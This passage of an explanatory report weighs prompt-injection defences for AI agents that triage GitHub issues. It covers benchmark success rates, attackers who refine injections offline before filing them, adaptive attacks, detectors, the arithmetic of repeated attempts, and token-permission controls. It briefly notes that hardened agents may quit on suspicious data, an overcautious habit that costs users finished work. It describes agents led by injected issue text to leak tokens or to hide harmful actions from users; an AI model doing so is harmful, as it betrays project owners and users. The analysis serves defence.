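Developers publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany their models. Several developers use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks people submitted to its public competitions. It covers coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen. The main measure is the chance that at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

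| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan |

The Anthropic figures come from its July 2026 results, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent with a single attempt. OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used 1,810 selected attacks. The Gemini figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica reports that Anthropic's models, by then including Claude Opus 5.5, came close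 behind the two Gemini models. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores in the table, so the companies evidently didn't run identical tests. Each company's figures can show how much its own models improved, but readers can't use the table to rank GPT-6 Astra against Claude or Gemini.

In OpenAI's internal test, which uses attacks by GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate fell to about one-third of its earlier level. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, which may partly explain the larger improvement in its internal test.

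The internal test also ranked the GPT-5.6 models differently from the census replay. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate in the internal test, at 2.94 per cent, against 3.32 for Terra and 3.77 for Sol. Yet in the census replay of real GitHub attacks, Luna followed some of the injected instructions, while Terra followed none. An owner who chose Luna over Terra for triage because of the internal test would have picked the model more vulnerable to those attacks.

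Attack success rates for coding can be lower still. VentureBeat reported that, in Anthropic's February 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. These results suggest that training has more than a small effect. But Opus 4.6's two results show that a model's score in one setting may not carry over to another, and few triage agents with a shell closely match the constrained coding test.

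### Trying again

Filing another issue costs an outside account nothing, and rewording is what got past the safeguard in the GitLost test.

A project can limit how often the agent runs and block accounts that file many strange reports. These measures slow an attacker who experiments on the live project, but much of the experimenting can happen elsewhere, where the maintainers can't see it. GitInject includes a mode that rebuilds the agent's prompt from the public workflow file, fills in the issue's text and sends the result straight to the model. One try takes under five seconds, compared with 60 to 120 seconds on GitHub. The attacker then files only the version that worked. This test doesn't reproduce the runner or any extra safeguards, so the issue may still fail on the real project.

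An attacker who learns from failures does better than one who reuses known texts. The PIPETTE researchers also tested their models against attackers that kept rewriting an injection for about 250 tries. These attackers succeeded on up to four of 40 tasks (10 per cent). The test was a stress test, using only tasks on which simple attacks had succeeded before training. The models were also small, and large ones may hold out longer.

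The same study found that training on more attacks doesn't always help. Two automated attack tools collected 7,132 and 4,282 successful injections against Qwen3-4B. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tried three new attacks. At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other. The pattern held in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers think that a tool that finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, keeps repeating it in new words. Training on thousands of versions of one trick may protect the model against that trick but not against others. The number of attacks a vendor used in training is therefore a poor guide to how the model will handle an unfamiliar one.

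Attackers working in large numbers have also broken every model they targeted. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes, report on a public competition to attack agents. Gray Swan, which ran it, counted 464 participants, more than 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models, or about 3 per cent. The rates ran from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are 2025 models that their makers have since replaced, so these rates don't describe current models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. An attack on an unattended triage agent doesn't have to do that, because nobody is watching the run.

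### Adding a detector

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks text for injections before the agent reads it. It doesn't have to do the user's task, so its makers can train it only to detect injections.

PromptGuard, one such detector, throws out any document it flags. In the PIPETTE study, it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE under one type of attack, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time, because the detector removed data the agent needed along with the attack. On an issue tracker, this would mean losing the bug report. Training can also keep an agent from finishing its task, since agents hardened by standard methods may learn to quit when data looks suspicious.

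False alarms are another problem, because hostile issues are rare even in projects that attract them. About one item in 2,000 on Gemini CLI's tracker was a known attack with hidden text. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legitimate reports would flag about 20 of them for each such attack. A person could review those 20, but dropping them automatically would silently discard real reports.

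Anthropic's Boris Cherny has made the strongest claim for combining these defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that the success rate of injections falls to about zero when Anthropic combines Opus 5's training with probes that look for injections and with Auto Mode in Claude Code. Even if this developer's claim about its own product is right, it supports the argument against relying on training alone, because two of the three layers are outside the model's training.

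### What repetition does to a low rate

If each hostile issue independently has a chance *p* of making the agent obey, the chance that at least one of *n* issues succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per issue | 15 issues | 100 issues | 500 issues | 1,000 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 63.4% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

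If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, a rate that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* called a meaningful risk, an attacker who files 500 issues is almost certain to succeed at least once. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker who files 1,000 issues still has a 63 per cent chance. Cutting the rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. This helps, especially if the project limits how often the agent runs, but it doesn't give the owner a rate below which attacks stop being worthwhile.

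The table assumes that attempts are independent, and published results suggest that this makes it too pessimistic. For Opus 5, a 0.2 per cent chance of a successful attack per attempt would give about 3 per cent after 15 independent attempts, but Anthropic measured 2.0 per cent. For Opus 4.6 with the graphical interface, a 17.8 per cent chance per attempt would make a successful attack almost certain within 200 independent attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6 per cent.

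The gap arises because an average does not show differences between targets. If one project in 100 always obeyed a certain text and the other 99 never did, the average rate would be 1 per cent. An attacker who filed that text 500 times with one randomly chosen project would have a 1 per cent chance of success, not the 99.3 per cent that 500 independent attempts would give. Sending identical issues to the same model with the same prompt is similar, since a model that refused a text once will probably refuse it again.

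Attackers may learn from each failure and revise their text, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. In that case, the table understates the risk rather than overstating it. The table is most useful as a warning against treating a single-attempt rate as the chance of a successful attack on a project.

### When a rare failure is acceptable

An obeyed instruction doesn't always cause harm. In GitInject's tests, some requests could not have worked even if the model had followed them, because the agent's sandbox removed the token from the environment or blocked traffic to outside servers. Branch rules and a publishing job that accepts only labels have the same effect.

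An owner can therefore reasonably accept an agent that occasionally obeys a stranger, provided its token grants few permissions. If GPT-6 Astra's 0.21 per cent failure rate applied to hostile issues, and attempts were independent, there would be an 88 per cent chance that the agent had obeyed at least once after 1,000 such issues. The result might be a wrong label if the agent can only apply labels, or published private files if it holds a classic token. The model fails equally often in both cases, so the token's permissions determine whether the failure is tolerable. The objection is correct, but it depends on a control other than training.

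Isbarov and colleagues also tested such controls without changing the model. Nine attacks through pull requests succeeded on the vendors' workflows, each against at least one model. A one-line setting that keeps the job's token out of the downloaded project files reduced the successful attacks to six, and the agents still completed all five ordinary review tasks. Also restricting the agent's tools and removing Markdown files from the download reduced them to two, but the agents completed only four of the tasks. Adding a filter that admitted only trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but the agents completed only three tasks, and outside contributors no longer got an automatic review.

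Training cannot stop one of the two remaining attacks, which fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters so that the repository's owner pays the model's provider to process it. With Claude Opus 4.7, each of these pull requests cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. At that rate, 100 of them would cost the owner about $32 even if the model refused every one.
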